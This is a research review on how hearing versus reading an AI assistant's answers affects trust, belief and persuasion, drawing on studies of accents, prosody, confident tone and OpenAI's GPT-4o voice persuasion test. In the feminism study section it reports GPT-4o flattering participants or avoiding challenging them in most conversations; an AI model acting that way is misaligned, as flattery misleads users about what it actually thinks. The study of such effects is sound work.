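Warmth also seems to matter. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a typed chatbot that had either a warm or a neutral style. The chatbot was right half the time. For example, when asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity, it suggested either Colombia, which is correct, or Venezuela. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version. Their agreement is a closer measure of overreliance than a credibility rating, because they had to choose an answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar result from Penn State for more conversational chatbots.

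By contrast, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found that people gave content similar credibility whichever interface displayed it, including ChatGPT's, Wikipedia's and plain text. Anderl and colleagues attribute the difference to the conversational side of ChatGPT being less noticeable in that study. This is possible, though such explanations are easy to find once the results are known. If it is right, a ChatGPT layout has little effect unless people see an exchange taking place.

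### How much of the loss comes from speech

Each p-value in the discernment table can be converted into a rough estimate of the difference between two groups, measured in standard errors (the typical amount by which chance shifts a difference). Because the three groups in each experiment were nearly equal in size, the encyclopedia-chatbot and chatbot-voice differences should add up to the encyclopedia-voice difference.

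| | Encyclopedia to chatbot (conversation) | Chatbot to voice (hearing) | Total | Share due to hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.25 | 2.33 | 3.58 | 65% |
| Second experiment | 2.18 | 0.43 | 2.61 | 16% |
| Both added together | 3.43 | 2.76 | 6.19 | 45% |

As a check on the method, the total for the second experiment has a distance of 2.61, which corresponds to p = .009, and the researchers report .008.

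So a little under half of the lost discernment seems to come from hearing the answer, and the rest from getting it in a conversation. This split is very uncertain, because the same rough method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for hearing's share that runs from about zero to nearly nine tenths. Pooling the two experiments gives p = .015 for conversation and p = .05 for hearing, so the effect of conversation is slightly better established.

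Participants only watched other people's exchanges. Anderl and colleagues expect conversation to have a stronger effect in real use, when people ask their own questions and the agent uses its own conversational wording. They expect the effect of hearing answers to stay about the same. Little evidence yet supports either expectation.

The distinction between voice and conversation hardly matters for somebody choosing between Alexa and Wikipedia, because Alexa has the disadvantages of both. But many people now choose between speaking to ChatGPT and typing to it. Both are conversations, so the relevant comparison for them is between the voice assistant and the text chatbot, where listeners did worse in one of two experiments.

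## Experiments in which text was trusted as much or more

In the experiments described so far, people listened to recordings or watched somebody else use an assistant. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) let people in Amsterdam ask the questions themselves. Their paper, *Trust by Interface*, reports that these participants trusted written answers most.

The same language model, GPT-4, produced all the answers. Each participant used it through a web chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot speaker, and a home-made robot with a loudspeaker in its body and a phone for a face. The Echo Dot and the robot had the same female voice.

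Participants looked up nine health questions, three with each interface, in an order that varied from person to person. They asked, for example, what causes memory loss or how to lower their heart rate, and they could ask follow-up questions. After each task they rated their trust in the information on an 11-item questionnaire about its credibility, usefulness and readability. They also rated each interface after using it and gave an interview at the end.

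The headline finding is weaker than it sounds. Only the difference between text and the robot was statistically significant (p = .024), while text and the smart speaker were practically tied (p = .628). The 2024 paper also gives a sample of 16 people but quotes interviewees numbered up to 20. The fuller account by Sun (2025), in *From aligned models to trusted interfaces*, a doctoral thesis, has 20 participants, 16 of them women and all under 35. These are the averages, with ratings from 1 to 5:

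| | Text | Smart speaker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.19 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
| Trust in the interface | 3.73 | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| Familiarity with this kind of interface | 3.60 | 2.35 | 1.60 |
| Intention to use it for health questions | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.70 |
| Tasks with follow-up questions, out of 60 | 10 | 7 | 14 |

Participants trusted information from text 0.06 points more than information from the smart speaker. When Sun adjusted for familiarity, ease of use and trust in the interface, the difference fell to 0.009 points (p = .898). *Interface Matters* (2025), the journal version, correctly reports that trust varied significantly across the interfaces, but it was the robot, not the smart speaker, that scored significantly lower.

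### Why people said they preferred to read

In the interviews, most participants said they trusted the text interface most. Many were used to looking up health questions on Google or medical websites, and the chat page reminded some of WhatsApp. They also found reading easier than listening. One said that a listener can do "a million other things in the meantime", and another complained that "if you missed one part, then you cannot go back". A third said that people who don't know what they missed don't know what to ask next.

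The format of the answers made this worse. Participants thought numbered lists worked well on a screen but were tiring and easy to forget when a voice read them out. They suggested starting with a summary or making the answer more like a story. Several wanted to know the sources. Some would happily use a voice for everyday matters, such as holiday ideas, but preferred text for questions about their health.

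The interviewers asked people directly whether they trusted one interface more than the others, and whether usability had affected their trust. Such questions encourage people to pick a favourite and find a reason for it. Right after getting an answer, the same people had trusted it about equally whether they read it or heard it from the smart speaker.

Utz explains that people believe spoken answers more because they can't go back over them, while the Amsterdam participants gave this as a reason to trust speech less. Both could be right, since someone who knows they can't go back over an answer may be a little warier of everything they hear and still miss the one sentence that is wrong. With accurate answers, only the wariness would show up in the ratings.

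### Nine questions about ChatGPT

Tessitore and colleagues (2026) compared typing to ChatGPT with talking to it. Participants used it for story-based tasks that required some careful reasoning, then answered nine questions based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use.

Speech was associated with higher general trust in technological systems (p = .019, d = 0.59). That effect is more than twice the advantage for voice in the German smart speaker experiments, but a person can trust technology in general without believing a particular answer. The questions closer to belief, about how truthful people found ChatGPT and how much they doubted its accuracy, showed no significant difference between speech and text. Neither did the questions about how useful and easy to use they found it.

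With nine questions, one positive result isn't very surprising. If speech had no effect and the nine answers were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of .019 or lower about 16% of the time. Answers from the same person are usually related, so the true figure is probably lower. This result would not pass a standard correction for nine tests, which requires a p-value below about .006.

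The lack of a difference in truthfulness is not very informative either. Assuming two equal groups and an ordinary t-test, the reported effect size and p-value imply about 66 participants. A study of that size would have only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect as small as the German one. Tessitore and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on the channel than on qualities such as accuracy and coherence, and they advise designers to spend their money on better answers. The advice is sensible, but the results don't show that voice has no effect on belief.

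### Fabricated speeches by real politicians

A much larger study, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to show that hearing something protects people from deception. In five preregistered experiments, 2,215 participants read, heard or watched short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some fabricated.

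In the first experiment, voice actors recorded the fabricated speeches. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each guess whether they were right. The third experiment used synthetic voices, and participants weren't told what share of the speeches were fake or whether their guesses were right. In the fifth, the researchers didn't mention fakes. They asked participants what came to mind and counted the responses that expressed suspicion.

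| | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, voice actors | 57% | 81% | 86% |
| Correct judgements, synthetic voices | 58% | 65% | 74% |
| Fabricated speeches that aroused suspicion unprompted | 7.3% | 13.0% | 32.4% |
| Real speeches that aroused suspicion unprompted | 4.8% | 8.6% | 6% |

Readers of the transcripts did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sound helped a lot when an actor imitated the president, and much less when the voice was synthetic. The missing feedback may explain some of that drop, but the second experiment compared the two kinds of voice directly in videos, and people caught 83% of the fakes voiced by actors and 72% of those with synthetic voices.

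Without prompting, sound alone did little to help people tell fabricated speeches from real ones. Listeners suspected fabricated speeches more often than readers did. They also suspected more of the real ones, although that increase could be due to chance. The gap in suspicion between fabricated and real speeches was 4.4 percentage points for audio and 2.5 for transcripts.

Even the modest benefit with synthetic voices may not last. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings they thought were fake. On fully synthetic speech, they did worse than chance and were overconfident. Yet they rated the sound quality of real and synthetic speech differently, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

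All of this concerns whether the politician really gave the speech, not whether the speech is true. An unemployment figure in a president's speech can be right or wrong whether the recording is genuine or cloned. People know roughly how Trump and Biden talk, so the sound of a recording helps them judge who made it, but it gives them little evidence about whether the figure is correct.

Users of a voice assistant already know that its speech is synthetic. It reads out true and false answers in the same voice, usually in the same tone, so being able to detect fake speech wouldn't help a listener tell which answers are true. Groh and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the German finding that listeners were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

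### Other recent comparisons

Three further studies compare speech and text, though none of them directly measures belief in false statements.

In *Voice or Text?*, Kuhail, Alimamy and Negreiros (2026) had 40 people use either a typed or a spoken agent to plan a holiday and navigate in a car, then answer open-ended questions. Participants in both groups judged the agent's authenticity mainly by its competence. They found voice more natural on the move. *Speech Interaction Enhances the Perceived Ease of Use* reports that speech did better for entertainment and text for finding information. This fits the Amsterdam participants who wanted holiday ideas from a voice and health information in writing, but a preference for one format doesn't show how carefully people judge the information they get in it.

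Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, studied whether people's trust in an AI matches the quality of its work. In their pilot study, people produced something with an AI system while following set rules. Those who used voice gave their instructions in fragments and got significantly worse results. The mismatch between trust and quality also seemed larger with voice, but the difference was not significant. If a larger study confirms this difference, equal trust in speech and text would not be reassuring, because people would be trusting worse work just as much.

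### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict with the German ones less than it first appears, and much of the conflict may come from the answers themselves. Sun and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4's answers were correct, but most probably were, since the questions covered common subjects such as flu and vitamin D. In the German experiments, voice mainly made false answers more credible and hardly affected true ones. That would explain why there was almost no difference between text and speech in Amsterdam.

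The German data, which include both kinds of answer, support this explanation. The Amsterdam data could test it only weakly. A doctor could check the 180 or so answers for mistakes, if the researchers kept them, but would probably find too few to compare. A better test would repeat the Amsterdam study with errors planted in some of the answers.

Small samples could also explain the lack of a difference. Sun and colleagues calculated that they needed 15 people to detect a medium-sized effect. An experiment needs roughly 500 people, split into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the German effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If everyone tries both formats, about 130 may be enough, depending on how closely each person's two ratings agree.

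The Amsterdam result is too imprecise to rule out a German-sized effect in either direction. Such an effect would be about 0.11 points on this scale, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.15 points in favour of text to 0.13 in favour of speech. The adjustment also holds ease of use and trust in the interface constant, which could remove part of the effect of speech if speech works through them. Google's *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), which had 2,165 participants and far more statistical power, found that adding a voice to on-screen text raised the text's rated accuracy.

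Using few test items is a separate weakness that recruiting more people does not fix. Groh and colleagues describe two earlier studies of false media with conflicting results. In one, people found three fake news stories more credible as video than as text or audio. The other used six fabricated and nine real political videos and found no difference between formats in how well people told them apart. Groh and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because each experiment samples so few of the possible videos. The same could easily be true of the German experiments, which used three false answers.

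The ratings also differed in that the Amsterdam questionnaire covered readability, which favours text, while Gaiser and Utz's did not. Text might therefore have scored higher without anyone believing it more, which the researchers could check by analysing the credibility items separately. The choice of question can matter, as in Tessitore and colleagues' study, where speech seemed to raise trust in technology but not perceived truthfulness.

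Live use brings problems that a recording doesn't have. In at least ten of its sixty tasks, the Echo Dot failed to understand the question the first time. Mishearing a question about heart failure could make people trust the device's answer less. But the robot misheard fewer questions and people still trusted its information less, so recognition errors can't explain the whole ranking. Sun could compare the tasks that needed repetition with those that didn't. But researchers would need to give some people a conversation and others a recording of the same answers to isolate the effect of live use, and none of these studies did.

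The German answers were also short search extracts, while GPT-4 often gave long lists. A longer spoken answer might be tiring and less trusted, or it might make an error harder to notice. The interviews make the first effect plausible, but nobody varied the length of the answers, so the effect of length can't be separated from the other differences between the studies.

These experiments also can't show how much depends on the quality of the voice. The Echo Dot and the robot had the same voice but got different ratings, so something besides the voice affected trust in the robot. In the political speeches, actors and synthetic voices produced different results only on the question of authenticity. Researchers would need to give the same answers in several voices and in writing to find out whether a more natural voice would have been trusted more than the text in Amsterdam.

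## The accent experiments: how the sound of a voice affects belief

Researchers studying whether some voices are more believable than others have mostly compared accents. Much of this work goes back to Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), who used only human speakers and argued in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* that a foreign accent makes statements seem less true because it makes them harder to understand.

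They recruited 30 native speakers of American English and dropped two who guessed the purpose. The rest heard 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can". Three speakers had a native accent, three a mild foreign accent and three a heavy one. After each statement, participants marked a 14-centimetre line running from "definitely false" to "definitely true". These are the average distances from the false end, in centimetres:

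| | Native accent | Mild foreign accent | Heavy foreign accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7.59 | 6.95 | 6.84 |
| Second experiment, with a warning | 7.47 | 7.52 | 6.90 |

In the first experiment, participants rated statements as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent, by about 5% of the length of the rating line. Prejudice is the obvious explanation, so Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to make the speakers' background irrelevant. Before listening, participants recorded a few statements themselves, reading from a text, and learned only afterwards which were true. They therefore knew that the speakers were just reading aloud too. This doesn't rule out prejudice completely, since people may react to an accent without meaning to.

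Lev-Ari and Keysar's own explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. They say people come to treat ease as a sign of truth because they hear true statements repeated more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to take in. People then make the same inference when the ease has another cause. For example, they are more likely to believe the written statement "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the letters makes it easier to read.

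In the second experiment, the researchers told 27 other people that the study was testing whether speech that is hard to understand is less likely to be believed. The warning seems to have removed the effect of a mild accent, but not of a heavy one. People also rated statements as less true when they found the speaker harder to understand, which fits the explanation that accents reduce belief by making speech harder to understand.

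The averages combine true and false statements, so they don't show whether accents affected discernment.

### Attempts to repeat the result

A later study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found a much larger effect. British listeners rated statements 60.48 out of 100 for truth when the speaker had a British accent and 38.23 when the accent was Polish. The gap was smaller among people who had first listened to eight short stories in Polish accents. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with the same recordings and 216 people in England. In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, they report averages between 53.20 and 54.83 for every combination of accent and prior listening, a difference of less than two points, compared with 22 in the original study.

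But the new listeners had much less trouble with the accent. When they wrote down Polish-accented sentences, those without practice got about 50 of the 60 main words right, compared with 36 in the original study. Barlow and colleagues point out that the fluency explanation predicts no effect if the speech was easy to follow. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the explanation, but it suggests that it applies to fewer listeners.

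*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni et al., 2024) had a similar problem. The study used 40 speakers and 60 Italian listeners, and was split evenly between native and foreign accents. New statements scored 3.58 out of 6 in a native accent and 3.50 in a foreign one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .39). The listeners found the foreign speakers almost as easy to understand as the native ones.

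Lorenzoni and colleagues doubt that their listeners had simply got used to the accents, because each listener heard only four statements from each speaker. They say that Lev-Ari and Keysar's speakers delivered fifteen each, but those fifteen were divided among three speakers, so each listener heard five from each. That is only one more than in Lorenzoni and colleagues' own study, which makes their argument much weaker.

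Hearing a statement a second time raised its rating by about 0.6 points in either accent. So how easy a statement is to process may well affect belief, even if these accents didn't make listening hard enough to affect it.

Other studies also give little reason to expect a general penalty for foreign accents. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021) found none among French speakers. A Swiss survey of 377 people also found none, although Barlow and colleagues note that the listeners showed stereotypes about the credibility of non-native speakers in a separate task.

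Regional accents are usually easier to follow than foreign ones, so any effect on belief is more likely to come from what people associate with the accent. In *From accent to content* (2025), 158 people from Madrid and the Canary Islands heard invented news items in both accents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the items scored 3.12 in a Madrid accent and 3.04 in a Canarian one. The difference was barely significant (p = .046), and in a Bayesian analysis the data were slightly more likely if accent had no effect. The study used only two speakers per accent, so the difference could come from those particular voices. Three earlier experiments found no difference between Spanish and Latin American accents.

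In *Compensation In Accent Perception*, Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci (2026) found the opposite of the usual prediction. The 137 adults in the study rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because those speakers seemed warmer. An accent can make a speaker harder to understand, suggest high or low status, or sound friendly, and these effects may work against each other. None of these studies supports a simple rule that assistants should speak in the listener's own accent or in a prestigious one.

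### British and American synthetic voices

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested accents in synthetic speech. They reused some of the answers from the German smart speaker experiments and made the false ones less accurate. The 199 participants were native speakers of American English who took part for course credit. Their average age was just under 20.

The researchers used eight of Amazon's text-to-speech voices, four American and four British, with two male and two female in each accent. They told participants that the answers came from a new smart speaker application called SearchBot. Each person heard eight answers, four true and four false, each in a different voice, and could not replay them. Participants then rated the information for accuracy, believability and authenticity on scales from 1 to 100. They separately rated the voice assistant for accuracy,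 believability, trustworthiness, competence and bias.

Accent affected how well participants distinguished true answers from false ones on only one of the three information ratings, accuracy. Participants rated true answers 12.0 points higher than false ones in American voices and 8.1 points higher in British voices. This gap was about a third smaller in British voices, a reduction similar to the one Gaiser and Utz found among listeners compared with readers. Participants also rated true answers about 9 points higher than false ones on believability and about 6 points higher on authenticity, with no significant difference between the accents.

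Judging by the reported model, discernment fell mainly because listeners rated false answers as more accurate. With frequent and infrequent users of voice assistants weighted equally, a British voice raised the accuracy rating of a false answer by about 3.5 points and lowered that of a true one by about half a point. In the German experiments, too, belief rose mostly for false answers.

This result is rather fragile. Using the article's t-value, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.3 to 7.5 points. The article also gives a standard error of 1.02 for this effect, but that can't be right, because it fits neither the t-value nor the errors for the two accents. A value of about 0.46 would fit both. Across the eight ratings, the models contained 32 tests involving accent, and three were narrowly significant. If accent had no effect and the tests were independent,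 three or more would be significant by chance about one time in five. In the study's favour, the researchers had predicted that accent would reduce discernment.

The other two significant results concerned experience with voice assistants. The 117 people who rarely or never used them rated information in a British accent 3.7 points higher for both accuracy and believability. The 82 who used one at least monthly showed no such preference. Experience may teach people to ignore the accent, or frequent users may differ in other ways.

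Accent had no significant effect on any of the five ratings of the voice itself, but participants rated the same voices about 4 points more trustworthy when the voices gave true answers. Frequent users also rated the voices about 4 points more trustworthy than infrequent users did, so although they ignored accent, they were not warier of the device.

The experiment suggests that the choice of voice can change how well people judge accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a difference between reading and listening.

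### Pace, pitch, noise and familiar-sounding voices

Penn State describes three studies in which people heard Alexa speak at different speeds and preferred a moderate one. They were less likely to see a slow Alexa as a partner, although most thought of it as a robot at any speed. The studies didn't measure whether people believed the synthetic voice. A slower voice might be less pleasant but give listeners more time to notice a contradiction.

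The largest experiment on pitch compared male and female voices, which differ in more than pitch. In *The sound of persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave all the agents the same instructions and randomly assigned them a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Overall, the voice made no difference to how persuasive the agents were. This is good evidence against a general advantage for deeper voices in political persuasion, though it may not apply to short factual answers.

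Miller and Hewgill showed in 1964 that audiences rated a human speaker as less competent the more often the speaker stumbled or paused. An assistant that never stumbles may therefore sound competent whatever it says.

The evidence on recording quality is mixed and also comes from human speakers. Newman and Schwarz reported in 2018 that people thought less of a scientist and the scientist's talk when the sound was poor. Souza and Markman, whose work Lorenzoni and colleagues review, added background noise to trivia statements and found that it did not change how true people thought the statements were. Poor sound may lower people's opinion of a speaker more readily than their belief in a single sentence.

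The effect of timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, may depend on who is listening. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), Kimberly Hyun analysed more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank* and more than 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns. Pitches did better when the speaker's timbre resembled the investor's, and campaigns did better when it was close to the average for the target audience. Successful speakers may also have differed in other ways, but in four experiments with advertisements, people also placed more trust in voices similar to their own.

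Hyun's findings concern advertising and investment, not factual answers. Still, a few seconds of audio are enough to copy a voice, and people give a voice assistant far more than that. A company could make each user's assistant sound a little like them, and the user might not notice.

### Stress that fits the meaning

Even in an ordinary accent, a synthetic voice can sound wrong if it stresses the wrong word. Suppose someone asks which camera to take on holiday. A person answering would normally stress the name of the camera, because that is the new information. If the question were what that camera is good for, they would stress "holidays" instead.

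Pauses can also change the meaning. *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech* (2025) gives the example "Anna dressed the baby in the crib", where the pauses can show whether "in the crib" describes where Anna dressed the baby or which baby she dressed. A voice that pauses in the wrong place makes the listener work harder, even when every word is correct.

Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested whether better-placed stress on words makes a voice more persuasive. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera through text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody fitted what the user already knew. People who heard the fitted voice had a better opinion of the brand than those who read the text. They also found the agent more human-like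 and the recommendation more personal, which the researchers think explains the effect.

Voorveld and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech must reach a certain quality before people respond to it as human-like. Such a threshold could help explain why earlier comparisons of voice and text disagree, since some voices may have reached it and others not. It also fits the analysis by Anderl and colleagues, in which Alexa's clumsy delivery may have hidden part of the voice's effect. But liking a camera brand is different from believing a false claim about the camera. Researchers could have the agent state some false specifications and test whether the better voice makes people less likely to notice them.

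### Enjoyment and caution

A pleasant voice might also make people less cautious. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, an October 2026 news item from the University of Kansas, describes a survey by Andrew Chen and colleagues of 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

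Humanlike qualities had no direct link with perceived risk once the analysis included enjoyment. Chen suggests that users judge the technology's safety by how they feel about it because they can't inspect it. The relationship between comfort and perceived risk was also curved, with perceived risk falling faster as people felt more comfortable.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests because the researchers used structural equation modelling, which relies on correlations, like the mediation analysis by Anderl and colleagues. The correlation may arise because people who worry little about security find it easier to enjoy a talking device. To test cause and effect, an experiment would have to randomly assign people a flat or lively voice on the same assistant.

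The survey's questions were also about security, not accuracy, so the results don't show whether people who enjoy an assistant and forget about privacy also forget to check its facts. Enjoyment may not make people less critical. In NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, people who identified with their assistant's personality enjoyed it more but were also much more critical.

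### When a guess sounds like a fact

People's voices often reveal how sure they are. Someone who knows the capital of Australia says "Canberra" at once, while someone who is guessing may pause and let their pitch rise at the end. A speaker's confidence is well calibrated if the answers that sound sure are right more often than those that sound doubtful. Human confidence is far from perfectly calibrated, but it helps listeners judge whether an answer is right.

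Most synthetic voices give listeners much less information about how certain an answer is. As *Do Prosody and Embodiment Influence the Perceived Naturalness* explains, text-to-speech software creates sound from written text alone. If a language model produces "The museum opens at nine", the software receives the same sentence whether the model had good grounds for "nine" or assigned "ten" almost the same probability. The listener can learn of any doubt only from the words. A speech-to-speech model doesn't have this limitation, but its tone won't necessarily match its accuracy.

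Suppose an assistant answers a hundred questions. It has good information for eighty and gets 95% of those right, and it guesses the other twenty and gets half right. That makes four errors among the informed answers and ten among the guesses. If every answer sounds the same, a listener who knows the assistant's record can only treat each one as 86% likely to be right, which is too low for most answers and far too high for the guesses. If the assistant sounded hesitant only when it was guessing, the listener could check those twenty answers and catch ten of the fourteen errors.

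The hesitation would have to depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong. If a company added pauses and "um" at random to make a voice sound natural, listeners would learn to ignore them.

Developers can already control the prosody of synthetic voices. Székely, Higginbotham and Possemato (2024) built a text-to-speech engine with adjustable prosody for *Voice and Choice*, though they used it to study politeness and whether people comply with requests. A more relevant study compared confident and doubtful tones in human and AI voices. Participants rated 320 utterances on 16 qualities, from acoustic properties to social impressions. A confident tone raised the ratings of both kinds of voice, but it raised them more for AI voices.

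So listeners respond to doubt in a synthetic voice, at least when they judge the speaker. The participants weren't judging whether the statements were true, so the result doesn't show that people would believe a doubtful-sounding answer less, let alone check it. Showing that would take an experiment with true and false answers, in which the voice hesitates more often over the false ones for one group and at random for another. If only the first group got better at telling true answers from false ones, listeners would be correctly using hesitation as a sign that an answer might be false.

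If people prefer AI voices that sound confident, as the ratings suggest, a company that chooses its voice by asking users which one they like will tend to remove doubt from the voice. Schmitt says in the LSE article that pressure to make systems seem seamless and trustworthy can also discourage companies from being open about the systems' limits. Stating the doubt in words ("I'm not sure, but I think it opens at nine") would at least work with any voice, provided the language model can tell when it is guessing.

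## OpenAI's persuasion test: whether a speaking model changes more minds

Persuasion is a change in what people think or choose. Researchers measure it by asking people the same question before and after a message, or by comparing people who got the message with people who didn't. Credibility ratings don't measure persuasion, because someone who already agreed with an answer may rate it 7 out of 7 without changing their mind.

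Even when people change their minds, the change may fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), typed conversations with AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers surveyed them again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found a more durable effect, 36% to 42% of which remained after a month. Durability matters a lot for an election but less for a question about a nosebleed, because the person acts on the answer within a minute.

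### Easy messages and hard ones

Psychologists were comparing the persuasiveness of speech, video and print by the 1970s. Chaiken and Eagly (1976) reported that the most persuasive medium depends on how difficult the message is. *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (Chaiken, 1975) describes an experiment with the same design, in which participants received an easy or a difficult version of a persuasive message on video, on audio tape or in writing. The easy version changed opinions most on video, less on tape and least in writing. The difficult version worked best in writing, less well on video and worst on tape.

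Chaiken explains this with an idea from the psychologist William McGuire, who split persuasion into taking a message in and accepting it. Writing helps people take the message in, while hearing or seeing a speaker may make them readier to accept it. Multiplying the two gives the share of people persuaded, as in these invented figures:

| | Take the message in | Accept it, if they took it in | Persuaded |
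|---|---|---|---|
| Easy message, read | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Easy message, heard | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Hard message, read | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Hard message, heard | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Chaiken found strong evidence that people take in more from writing, but little direct evidence that they accept more of what a speaker says. Confident delivery made no significant difference to opinions, although listeners think better of AI voices that sound confident.

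If the explanation is right, speech should have its biggest advantage with short, simple answers, such as the number of bones in the body, and less of one with harder answers, such as a comparison of four mortgages. Much of what people want from a voice assistant is short and simple. A company that shortens its spoken replies because people dislike listening to long lists may also make those replies more persuasive, whether they are true or false.

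Listeners who struggle to follow a false answer may also miss its contradictions. Speech could therefore make a difficult answer less persuasive when it is true but more persuasive when it is false, a possibility Chaiken's experiment didn't test.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a voice test with more than 3,800 people. They lived in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race fairly safe for one party, presumably to keep the experiment from affecting a close race.

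Some participants listened to an audio clip from either GPT-4o or a person. Others had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o or another person. OpenAI measured how far both groups' hypothetical party preferences shifted, then surveyed them again a week later.

| | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human effect | GPT-4o's effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 78% | −0.72% |
| Conversation | 65% | 0.8% |

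OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's voice was no more persuasive than a person, and rated it low risk under thresholds it had registered in advance.

The ratios compare GPT-4o's effect with the effect of humans, so they do not show how many minds it changed. GPT-4o's clips shifted preferences by 3.9 points if the human clips shifted them by 5, but by only 0.78 points if the human clips shifted them by 1. The ratio for conversations may be lower because the human conversations had a larger effect than the human clips, so it does not show that talking to GPT-4o persuaded people less than listening to it.

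A week later, both of GPT-4o's effects were close to zero, and without margins of error it is hard to say whether either effect persisted. OpenAI also played participants clips supporting the opposing side, but only after the follow-up survey, so those clips can't explain the small effects.

### Why the test doesn't compare speech with text

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as marginally medium for text, one level higher than for voice. It tested the two differently, so the ratings don't show that the model persuaded people better in writing. For text, OpenAI measured opinions on selected political topics and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, OpenAI measured a different outcome and used a different human comparison.

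Comparing GPT-4o's clips with human ones doesn't isolate the effect of the voice, because the words may have differed too. A simple, direct comparison would have been to give some participants a transcript of the GPT-4o clip that others heard.

The test also provides little evidence about false answers, since a party preference is neither true nor false. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI warns that a human-like voice may worsen the problem of invented facts by "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust", a risk the persuasion test did not examine.

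OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and the test predates assistants that can listen and talk at the same time. No laboratory seems to have published a comparable voice test of a current model. The large study involving the UK AI Security Institute used typed conversations.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested spoken persuasion more recently in *The AI's Poker Face*, though they also used GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 616 people in the UK either to talk with the model or to record their own views without it. The conversations averaged about ten minutes. Participants rated their views before and afterwards on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far).

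The researchers never told GPT-4o to persuade anyone. When they told it to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points towards that view, compared with the group that had no conversation. It moved people 0.38 points the other way when told to hold the opposite view, and 0.37 points towards "not far enough" even when given no side to take.

Participants were poor judges of these effects. They rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although its actual effect differed. They also rated it more persuasive when it flattered them or avoided challenging them, but this behaviour had no detectable link with whether they changed their minds. GPT-4o behaved this way in at least 87% of conversations in every group, so there were few other conversations to compare. Still, the results are a reason not to use people's ratings of a spoken answer to measure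 its effect on their opinions.

The experiment shows that a speaking model can change opinions. It had no typed conversations for comparison and no later survey, so it doesn't show whether a speaking model changes opinions more than a typing one would, or how long the changes last.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included both typed and spoken conversations, and in each format AI persuaded people more than control conversations did. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version, which is too few for a useful comparison. They also saw a transcript as they talked, so they could read the arguments as well as hear them.

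### Buying a suitcase and answering a medical assistant

Marketing researchers have come closer to comparing speech with text, but their results seem mixed. In *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour*, 130 voice assistant users in the US read or heard a recommendation for a suitcase or a restaurant. Those who heard it found it more credible, and the researchers conclude that this extra credibility made people more willing to buy.

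Their own figures give reason to doubt that. Credibility rose, but the correlation between hearing the recommendation and intending to buy was only 0.019, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

A second experiment asked 401 people to choose whether to buy the recommended option, look for something else or keep $85. Hearing the recommendation raised the odds of buying by about 60%. According to the researchers' model, the share of buyers would rise from about 14% to 20% for a restaurant with a female recommender, and from about 34% to 46% for a suitcase with a male one. The article reports a p-value below .01 for the effect of voice, but a rough calculation from its figures gives about .04, which is weaker evidence.

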